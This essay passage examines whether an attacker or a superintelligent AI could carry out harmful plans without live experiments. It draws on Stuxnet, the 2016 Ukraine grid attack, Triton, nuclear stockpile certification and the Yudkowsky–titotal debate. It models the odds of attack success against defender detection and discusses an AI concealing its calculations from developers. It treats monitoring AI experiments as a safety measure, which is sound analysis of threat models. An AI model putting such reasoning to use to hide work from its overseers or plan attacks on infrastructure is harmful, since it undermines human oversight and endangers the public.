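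The software's mistake was logical, so a simulator could have exposed it, but the simulated parachute was probably too gentle to trigger it. BBC News' *Schiaparelli* reports that the inquiry thought the lander could still have survived with other checks in place, which supports the case for plans with a wide margin for error.

Although ESA had good simulators, it still paid for a live trial, intending Schiaparelli partly as a rehearsal. According to ESA's *ExoMars 2016* (2017), the inquiry also had to work out what the lost demonstration meant for a mission planned for 2020.

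### Nuclear warheads without nuclear tests

The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992. Since then, its weapons laboratories have used simulation, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and records of the earlier tests to certify that the warheads would work. Physical testing of other parts continues, and *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026) describes a new vehicle for it.

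The laboratories use a method that they call quantification of margins and uncertainties. It compares the margin M, which is how far the predicted performance exceeds the minimum required, with the uncertainty U:

confidence ratio = M / U.

This is nearly the same as Ben-Haim's measure of robustness, and it has the same weakness, because U covers only the errors somebody has thought of. Old records show how far off simulations are for tested designs, but nobody knows whether simulations of a new design would be off by a similar amount.

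Even for existing warheads, people have disagreed about how long the old tests remain relevant. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Warheads* (2007) describes the worry that small changes accumulate until a warhead has only a weak link to the design that was tested. Kristensen and Oelrich's *JASON and Replacement Warheads* (2009) reports that JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, found no evidence that ageing and refurbishment had made certification riskier.

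New designs are a harder case. In the 2000s, the United States considered one, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which was supposed to enter service without a nuclear test. JASON reviewed the plan in 2007 and wrote that "certification is not yet assured", according to the Arms Control Association. Arms Control Wonk's *JASON Questions RRW* (2007) reports that the group wanted new experiments, better computational tools, and a better understanding of how the results related to data from past explosions.

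NNSA, the agency in charge, drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same review. In *Independent Scientific Review Confirms Technical Approach to RRW*, it stressed that its approach, with improvements, could establish that the warhead was certifiable without a test. That is compatible with JASON's view that the approach might work but that the laboratories had not yet shown that it did.

The laboratories also kept the new design close to old ones. The National Academies found that the margins method could help certify new designs without nuclear tests, but described a plan that started from tested designs. Two laboratories had competed for the work, and the officials chose to stay near the validation domain. According to the physicist Hafemeister, the winning design was more cautious and had been through a nuclear test, while its more creative rival had not.

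The programme ended before anyone built the warhead, but the question is still current. *U.S. Navy Advances New W93 Nuclear Warhead for Trident Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* (Satam, 2026) reports progress on another new warhead.

Stockpile certification shows that experts can become confident without a final test, but not that they are right, because no one has checked with an explosion. It also depends on a large stock of past tests that few others have. When Americans debated a return to testing in 2025, experts warned that other countries would follow and catch up on nuclear knowledge (Losey, 2025, *Experts*). That warning makes sense only if designers still learn something from real explosions that they don't learn from their simulators.

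Someone planning to attack a factory or power grid usually has neither the parts to test nor decades of test records. Three well-documented attacks on industrial equipment show how attackers have dealt with this lack.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm designed to sabotage the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Mail & Guardian's *Israel tested worm linked to Iran’s atomic woes* (2011) relays a New York Times report that Israel had tested the worm over two years at its Dimona nuclear complex, on real centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's. *Israel tested Stuxnet on Iran, with US help* (2011) cites the same report as saying that American and Israeli intelligence services had developed the worm together.

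The report relied on unnamed intelligence and military experts, so outsiders can't check it. The security researcher Ralph Langner studied the worm itself and also concluded that its makers had built a full working replica of the equipment. Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) quotes his analysis. Langner wrote almost three years after the newspaper report, so the two accounts may not be independent. The details of the rehearsal are much less certain than the conclusion that some government was responsible.

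Langner attributed the cost of the replica to the attackers' wish to disguise the damage as ordinary unreliability. He estimated that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. An attacker who didn't care about being noticed might have needed less rehearsal.

A reader of that blog asked why the makers hadn't just used a supercomputer. Other readers replied that building a simulator would require measuring the machines in detail and then checking the simulator against them. With the machines already in the laboratory, it might be simpler and cheaper to test the worm on them directly. These commenters are strangers, but their argument is sound. Stuxnet's makers may have used replicas because they already had them, so their choice doesn't prove that simulation would have failed.

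Sources also disagree about how well the rehearsed plan worked. The 2011 news reports said the worm had apparently shut down a fifth of Iran's centrifuges. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence of its impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argues that Iran may even have benefited. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Testing on a replica can show whether an attack breaks a machine, but not how quickly the machine's owners will replace it or what they will change afterwards.

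### Ukraine, 2016

In December 2016, hackers cut power to part of the Kyiv region. Power returned after just over an hour, compared with up to six hours after an attack on Ukraine's grid a year earlier. At first, analysts treated the 2016 attack as a similar attempt to cause a blackout.

The industrial security company Dragos later reassessed the attack and concluded that the attackers had meant to follow the blackout with physical damage but failed. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* reports that they failed because one of their tools contained errors and they took over fewer systems than they had intended.

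Even a modest rehearsal, against one real device or an accurate emulation of it, might have revealed the tool's errors. The case therefore supports the view that untested plans fail, but it doesn't show that this plan needed testing on physical equipment. Nobody outside the group knows what rehearsal it did.

The attack may not have been the group's first, either. In its 2017 analysis *CRASHOVERRIDE*, Dragos expressed "high confidence" that the group had direct ties to Sandworm, the team that it says targeted Ukrainian utilities in 2015. If so, the attackers could have learned from the 2015 attack, but the new part of their plan still failed.

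The attackers' larger aim is less certain than the blackout. One researcher at Dragos inferred it from the malware and the order of events, and no attacker has confirmed it. Dragos grants that the tools might not have caused the damage even if they had worked, because a power grid has many other safeguards. The attackers would have needed an accurate model of those safeguards as well as working software.

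### Triton, 2017

The Triton malware was discovered because it triggered the safety system it was apparently meant to defeat. E&E News identifies the target as Petro Rabigh, a large refinery and chemical complex in Saudi Arabia. Intruders had got into its safety system, which shuts down part of the plant when conditions become dangerous. In June 2017, the system shut down part of the plant for no obvious reason. The manufacturer's specialists examined a controller in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted.

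The plant shut down again on 4 August and stayed down for more than a week. This time investigators looked further and found the malware.

Investigators generally believe that the shutdowns were accidents. Fortune (2017) reports that the security company FireEye believed the attackers had been probing the system to learn how it worked. FireEye's subsidiary Mandiant stated this with only "moderate confidence", according to The Washington Times (2017). US prosecutors allege that the malware caused a fault that led to both shutdowns (Department of Justice, *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*).

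If FireEye is right, the attackers were experimenting on the target itself, much as Booz Allen's AI agents learned about equipment by operating it. E&E News reports that they had already tailored the malware to the exact model and software version in the plant. With that knowledge they got the malware onto the controllers, but they couldn't keep the controllers running normally. A better rehearsal might have prevented the fault, depending on its cause and on what tests the attackers had already done, which is not public.

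The attribution has become firmer but is still not certain. In 2018, FireEye said with high confidence that a research institute in Moscow had been involved, but it had no specific evidence that the institute had built the malware. The US Treasury sanctioned the institute in 2020, as E&E News reports. A grand jury indicted one of the institute's employees in 2021. The Department of Justice notes that an indictment is only an allegation, and no court has tested this one.

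### The attacks that nobody noticed

These three histories can't show how often attacks on industrial equipment work, because an attack has to be noticed before anyone can study it. Langner found that the more complex and stealthy version of Stuxnet came first, and that investigators discovered the simpler one comparatively soon after its release. At Petro Rabigh, the specialists who examined the first shutdown took it for a malfunction. Without a second shutdown, Triton might have stayed hidden for much longer.

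Suppose 10 of 20 attacks succeed and look like ordinary breakdowns. If investigators recognize three of the successes and nine of the failures as attacks, the success rate in the public record is 3 in 12, or 25%, instead of 50%. Well-rehearsed attacks would be especially likely to be missing from that record.

The bias can also run the other way. A plan that has no effect gives nobody a reason to investigate, and a plan that an attacker abandons before trying it leaves no public record. The known cases are therefore better evidence of how plans fail than of how often they fail.

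### Ten plans and one mistake

A planner who can't be sure of any single plan could try several. If each of n plans has a chance p of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an attacker tries ten independent plans, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 65%. The attacker could then expect some success even if no particular plan meets the fourth premise.

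But plans from the same simulator are unlikely to be independent. If all ten work only when one doubtful assumption is true, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one works stays at 10%. Reliability engineers call this *common-cause failure*, and it is why a second parachute with the same design fault adds little safety.

Most real cases probably lie in between. In every row of the table, a single plan has a 10% chance of success. The rows differ in how much of the risk comes from an error that would ruin all the plans at once.

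| Chance of a shared error that ruins every plan | Each plan's chance if there is no such error | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 20% | 45% |
| 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 100% | 10% |

Making more plans can't overcome an error they all share. If the chance of such an error is 80%, even a thousand plans have at most a 20% chance of producing a success. A planner would do better to make the plans less alike, by using simulators that different people built from different data, or by choosing targets with different weaknesses. Ten copies of the same AI system might not help much, since they would probably make similar assumptions where data was missing.

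When plans may share an error, a failure also lowers the remaining plans' chances. In the third row, the first plan has a 10% chance of working. If it fails, a shared error becomes more likely, and the next plan's chance drops to 5.6%. After three failures, the next plan's chance is about 1.5%. If the plans were independent, it would still be 10%.

### What a failed attempt costs

The arithmetic so far leaves out the defenders' response. After the second shutdown, Petro Rabigh changed passwords and brought in outside investigators, and the attackers had to fight to keep their access. CCDCOE's *Triton (2017)*, a case summary from a NATO-affiliated research centre, reports that the malware, once public, prompted a good deal of research into protecting safety systems everywhere. Prosecutors allege that the same group tried and failed to get into a US refinery owner's computers in 2018.

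Suppose an attacker makes up to n independent attempts one after another, and each failure has a chance a of alerting defenders who then block all the rest. The chance of success becomes

p · (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r), where r = (1 − p)(1 − a).

An attacker who makes ten attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If each failure has a 20% chance of alerting the defenders, the overall chance falls to 34%. If each has a 50% chance, it falls to 18%, and nearly all of that comes from the first few attempts. If every failure alerts the defenders, the attacker effectively has one attempt and a 10% chance.

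Petro Rabigh's first shutdown shows that a failed attack doesn't always alert the target. Plants break down for ordinary reasons, and an owner who expects breakdowns may not look for an intruder. An attacker could also launch all ten plans at once, before anyone can react. That restores the 65% chance if the plans are independent, but the attacker would need access to ten targets at the same time and couldn't use the first failure to correct the other nine plans. An attacker who waits to see what went wrong can correct them, but is then learning from live trials.

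## Whether greater intelligence could replace experiment

All the evidence so far comes from people or existing AI systems. Someone who believes the strong form can accept it and still argue that engineers need live trials only because they aren't clever enough to manage without them.

### The case for thinking instead of testing

The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes an imaginary world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern, and after about a month and a half people have received a message of 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, roughly the size of one small photograph. From a few such messages, sent ten years apart, they work out much of the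 physics of the senders' universe.

Yudkowsky argues that people, Einstein included, extract only a tiny part of the information in their observations. He claims that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, could watch a falling apple through a webcam and be considering general relativity by the third frame. Information theory allows for much of this. On average, each new bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 bits could in principle narrow a million possibilities to one.

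*AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) applies the idea to catastrophe. Its usual example is an AI that designs microscopic machines and persuades people to make them. Nobody has built such machines. In the version published by MIRI, his research institute, Yudkowsky argues that a million failed attempts would be too expensive, so any AI that solved such a problem would have to reason well beyond the situations in its training. This requirement isn't evidence that anyone can build such an AI.

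Ruthenis makes a more abstract argument in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*. Practical skill consists of knowing which action is likely to achieve a goal in some environment. Anyone who knows how the environment works and what the goal is can work out the action:

good action = f(environment, goal)

The formula has no separate term for practice. Someone who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses can see that the centre square is a good opening move before playing a game. In Ruthenis's view, practice helps only by revealing how the environment works, and people rely on it because it is usually the easiest way to find out.

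A clever planner might also avoid depending on what it doesn't know. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that if a design depends on a precise measurement, a more intelligent designer can pick another that is "more robust to uncertainty" (*Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, Understanding AI, 2023). Lego bricks, for example, click into place without any measuring.

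### Known laws and the cost of using them

Critics mostly accept that people already know the relevant laws of physics. The blogger titotal, who works in computational physics and disputed the webcam claim, points out that an AI with internet access does not need to deduce relativity from an apple because it can look the theory up.

Applying the laws of physics is much harder than knowing them. Physicists can't solve the exact equation even for table salt, so they rely on approximations. A superintelligence might find better approximations, but nobody knows how much better. An AI with a secret plan would also have to hide its calculations. As titotal notes, developers might investigate or replace a model that ran unusually slowly.

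The LessWrong post *Contra EY* (2022), a reply to *AGI ruin*, says that an AI could replace experiments with simulation only if it could simulate physical systems perfectly and efficiently. It says efficient simulation is doubtful because many of the problems involved may be NP-hard, meaning that mathematicians expect no fast method to solve every case exactly.

This standard is too strict, because a planner rarely needs an exact answer. Finding the shortest route through a long list of cities is NP-hard, but for ordinary distances a fast method always finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest. Planners can also use coarser models, as astronomers do when they predict planets' orbits with Newton's laws and ignore the atoms inside the planets.

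A commenter on Ruthenis's essay replies that people need most of their experiments to find such coarse models and learn where they hold. Newton's laws happen to work very well for planets, but rocket engines have no equally simple model. The reply is sound, but it applies more strongly to molecular machines than to exploits, because engineers have already developed coarse models of pumps and power grids. An attacker doesn't have to derive them from the behaviour of atoms.

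The critics' most confident estimate also concerns molecular machines. titotal divided Yudkowsky's scenario into five stages and estimated a more than 99% chance that at least one could not succeed within the first few tries with almost no experiments. A 40% chance of success at each of five independent stages would give about the same figure. titotal calls the judgements about each stage guesses and adds that they don't rule out other plans.

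Of all the obstacles, the cost of computing is probably the one that intelligence can reduce most, because people find better algorithms by thinking.

### What a proof checker can settle

AI's results in mathematics in 2026 are the best evidence so far that reasoning alone can go far beyond what people have achieved. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that month. The conjecture concerns how well fast methods can approximate the answers to hard problems. His *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) describes AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the difficulty of algebraic calculations that had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic and then OpenAI released these proofs that month. All the proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every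 step of a proof.

These results count against part of Lee's argument. Lee suspected in 2023 that AI would level off near human performance on many tasks once it reached the limits of human knowledge. In mathematics, AI has gone further, because it can produce new mathematical knowledge without making any observations.

An AI searching for a proof can try a million arguments, and Lean will reject the faulty ones with very little computation. Running software similarly shows whether it works, and the agents that solved AISI's cyber ranges could see whether each step had worked. *AGI ruin* cites AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. AlphaZero also had reliable feedback, because a computer can apply the rules of Go exactly.

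Lee thinks computer chess has misled people because both players see the whole board and the rules never change, whereas military planners work with incomplete and partly wrong information.

Lean can check statements about physical systems too, but only once somebody has supplied the numbers. It could verify a proof that the caretaker's room reaches 20 °C by eight if the heating goes on at 5:52 and K = 20, τ = 90 and θ = 3. If the real K is 18, the proof is still correct, but the room will be below 20 °C at eight.

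Even in software, a test covers only what its designers chose to measure. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites a programming benchmark in which AI graders accepted many proposed changes to real projects. Those projects' maintainers would have rejected almost half of the accepted changes.

One of the new proofs also shows a limit on what any planner can compute quickly. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is NP-hard. If NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, as mathematicians believe, then no amount of intelligence will produce a fast method that beats those approximations in every case. The cases a planner meets may be much easier than the worst ones, so this limit may matter less in practice.

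The advances in mathematics therefore mainly affect how much computing a planner needs and how much it can deduce from the laws and measurements it already has. They are not evidence that it can do without the measurements.

### Getting more from old observations

Better algorithms don't help if a model leaves out an effect that matters, as logical simulators leave out Rowhammer. Yudkowsky would answer that existing observations probably contain signs of such effects that people have failed to notice.

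General relativity is a real example. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that the theory correctly predicted a feature of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory gets wrong. Astronomers tested it on new data only later, during the solar eclipse of 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers didn't need the eclipse to know the theory was right.

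General relativity's explanation of Mercury's orbit is a good case of validation with old data, because the theory has no adjustable number that Einstein could have tuned to fit the orbit. But this validation was possible only because astronomers had already recorded the orbit precisely enough to show that it differed from what Newton's theory predicted. A plant's everyday records contain no such evidence of an effect that appears only when the plant runs far outside normal conditions.

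New data also matter more in *That Alien Message* than its moral suggests. After years of studying the first message, the story's geniuses still have two rival theories. The first 128 bits of the second message, about two minutes of flickering, settle the matter, and the third message forces a major revision of the winning theory. The geniuses also distrust theories that merely fit the data, so they show talented students the first 32 rows of a message and test the students' theories on the other 224. An AI could similarly train a fresh copy of itself on only part of the available records and test it on the rest.

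Ruthenis offers a more recent example, AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It found patterns in existing data that people had missed, which is fair evidence that other datasets also contain such patterns. However, it learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

Reed argues that for most tasks the relevant data don't exist, so even a perfectly efficient learner would have nothing to learn from. The internet has plenty of descriptions of these tasks and advice about them, but few step-by-step records of people doing them. Reed compares learning from this material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the code people post online is the work itself.

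Reed asks whether AI could become superhuman at nearly everything without leaving the data centre, whereas an attacker needs only one plan that works. The description still fits industrial failures, which engineers write about far more often than they measure.

A more intelligent AI can probably find many effects that are missing from a simulation but have left traces in existing data. It may also predict some that have left no traces, by working out the consequences of known laws. A planner who relies on such a prediction still has to judge whether the effect is large enough to matter in the real system, and that judgment depends on how accurate the calculation is.

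### Fewer experiments or none

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even very intelligent planners must sometimes wait for results. They give the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, but no vehicle can cut it below the hour spent in the shop. In general, if a fraction f of a job becomes s times as fast, the speed of the whole job increases by a factor of

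1 / [(1 − f) + f/s],

which is 2.5 in this example.

They argue that intelligence can shorten the last hour too, and list six ways. Four still use experiments: finding a faster test, running many cheap tests at once, combining several tests into one, and building faster testing equipment. These support the modest claim that AI would need fewer trials. Only two avoid experiments altogether, by finding the answer in old observations or by building something that works whatever the answer is.

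Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* reports another concession in the book's online material, that predicting the physical world accurately might require experiments. Ruthenis makes a similar concession in reply to a comment, writing that engineers could build a rocket that works the first time if they learned the relevant physics from small experiments, including some that don't involve rockets. They would then need no live trial of the rocket, but they wouldn't be relying on simulation alone.

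Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a middle position. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things are in short supply, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". The limits he considers include a slow outside world, a lack of data, the complexity of some systems, and human rules and habits. He still expects powerful AI to speed up biology at least tenfold, so that 50 to 100 years of progress take 5 to 10. If thinking took no time and the speed-up were exactly tenfold, the formula would imply that thinking can't shorten a tenth of today's work.

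One reader objected that nobody can be confident these bottlenecks are unavoidable, given how much thought AI could devote to them. The objection is reasonable for science as a whole, since AI could design faster laboratories. But it doesn't help a planner who works by simulation alone, because using a faster laboratory still means taking new measurements.

*Contra EY* argues from history that new technology takes decades, no matter how clever its inventors are. The Wright brothers spent four years building a successful aeroplane, and mass production came 23 years later. LEDs took at least 30 years to get from experiments to useful lighting. A commenter replies that many such delays had other causes, including a lack of interest, money or suitable materials. That seems right, and the time to mass production is a poor measure of how many experiments an invention needs.

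The post's examples of fast engineering are more relevant to exploits. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days because its engineers could draw on decades of earlier work. Someone who wants to make an existing pump behave harmfully also works with a mature technology. The long history of the aeroplane is therefore better evidence about molecular machines than about exploits.

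Lee gives the example of Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials in search of a good light bulb filament. Modern calculations might have ruled out most of them, but Edison would probably still have had to test the rest.

### Facts that no available data reveal

A commenter on Ruthenis's essay asks how well a superintelligence could play an unfamiliar pinball table if it had seen only a photograph. The photograph doesn't show the slight irregularities in the surface or the uneven wear on the bumpers. Knowing the laws of physics doesn't help either, because they are the same for every table. The commenter thinks an AI would need far fewer practice games than a person, and perhaps none if it could scan the table with sensors, but a scan is itself a new measurement.

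Ruthenis replies that the laws of physics are simpler than the details of one table, and that every observation carries some information about those laws. This is a good reason to think a superintelligence could learn general laws from existing data, but in making the argument Ruthenis also concedes the point about local facts.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows why thinking harder can't fill such a gap. If h is a possible fact and D is all the available data, then

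P(h | D) = P(h) · P(D | h) / P(D).

If the data D are equally likely whether or not a hypothesis h is true, then P(D | h) equals P(D), and observing the data doesn't change the probability of h. *That Alien Message* accepts this, noting that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

Suppose the caretaker thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody has partly closed a valve since the drawings were made. The drawings would look the same either way, so studying them leaves the chance at 10%. Suppose the files also contain a plumber's invoice that would be four times as likely to exist if somebody had partly closed the valve. Finding it raises the chance to 31%. A cleverer caretaker is more likely to find the invoice and understand what it implies, but can't be certain without checking the valve or the radiators.

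Some facts leave almost no traces. titotal imagines an AI that has chatted with someone for a week and has to guess the name of that person's first cat. If the cat already had its name when the family adopted it, hardly anything in the conversation would help the AI guess it.

Industrial sites are full of such facts. Lee argues that much economically important knowledge is in people's heads or in private databases, and draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who made a similar argument against central planning. An attacker can steal a database but can't get a setting from it that nobody recorded. Investigators of the Iberian blackout ran into many gaps of that kind, even with the companies' help.

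Greater intelligence therefore helps less with missing local facts than with any other obstacle. It can make better use of whatever evidence exists, but where there is none, even a superintelligence has to guess.

### Plans that do not need the missing fact

A planner may not need to know the missing fact, and this is probably the best reply available to defenders of the strong form. Decision theorists define the value of a fact as the difference between how well a planner can expect to do with it and without it:

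value of knowing θ = E[max U(plan, θ)] − max E[U(plan, θ)]

Here θ is the unknown fact, U is how well a plan works, E is the average over the possible values of θ, and max means choosing the best plan.

Suppose the caretaker's building has two heating circuits, either of which can warm the room by itself. One is blocked, and it is equally likely to be either. If the system can run only one circuit at a time, the caretaker has a 50% chance of choosing the one that works, and knowing which is blocked would raise that to 100%. If both can run at once, the caretaker can be sure of a warm room by switching on both, so knowing which is blocked would not improve the odds.

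Yudkowsky and Soares recommend the same approach on a larger scale. A superintelligence could take its ten best guesses about how the world works and build a device that succeeds under any of them. Their example is the GPS satellites, which engineers programmed with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. But that design let engineers choose the clock after launch, using measurements from orbit. An attacker could copy the approach if it could measure the target's state and adjust its actions during the attempt, much as a walking robot corrects its balance. Without those measurements, one fixed set of actions would have to work in every case.

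Covering many possibilities can also take a lot of work. Three unknown facts with ten possible values each produce 1,000 combinations. If the facts don't affect one another, a planner can deal with them separately, using at most 30 provisions, but otherwise the plan may have to handle each of the 1,000 combinations. If the planner's guesses have a 90% chance of including the truth, the planner can't count on more than a 90% chance of success, even with a plan that handles every guess perfectly.

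A commenter on *Contra EY* suggests that an AI could avoid parts whose behaviour is hard to predict and use more of the parts it understands, even if the result is larger and more complicated. Bostrom's Lego comparison depends on the same freedom to choose a design. Inventors have that freedom, but an attacker must work with equipment that someone else designed, often with protection against the simplest ways of causing harm.

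The attacker can still choose among many targets and look for one whose weakness hardly depends on unknown details. A more intelligent planner should be better at finding such a target and at recognizing when its reasons for confidence are poor. But the optimizer's curse applies to the choice of target too, so the planner will tend to overestimate how vulnerable its chosen target is.

If no robust plan exists, the planner has to run experiments or accept a high chance of failure. titotal argues that experiments would slow an AI down, give it more opportunities to make mistakes, and make it more likely to be noticed. On that view, watching for experiments by AI systems could be an important safety measure.
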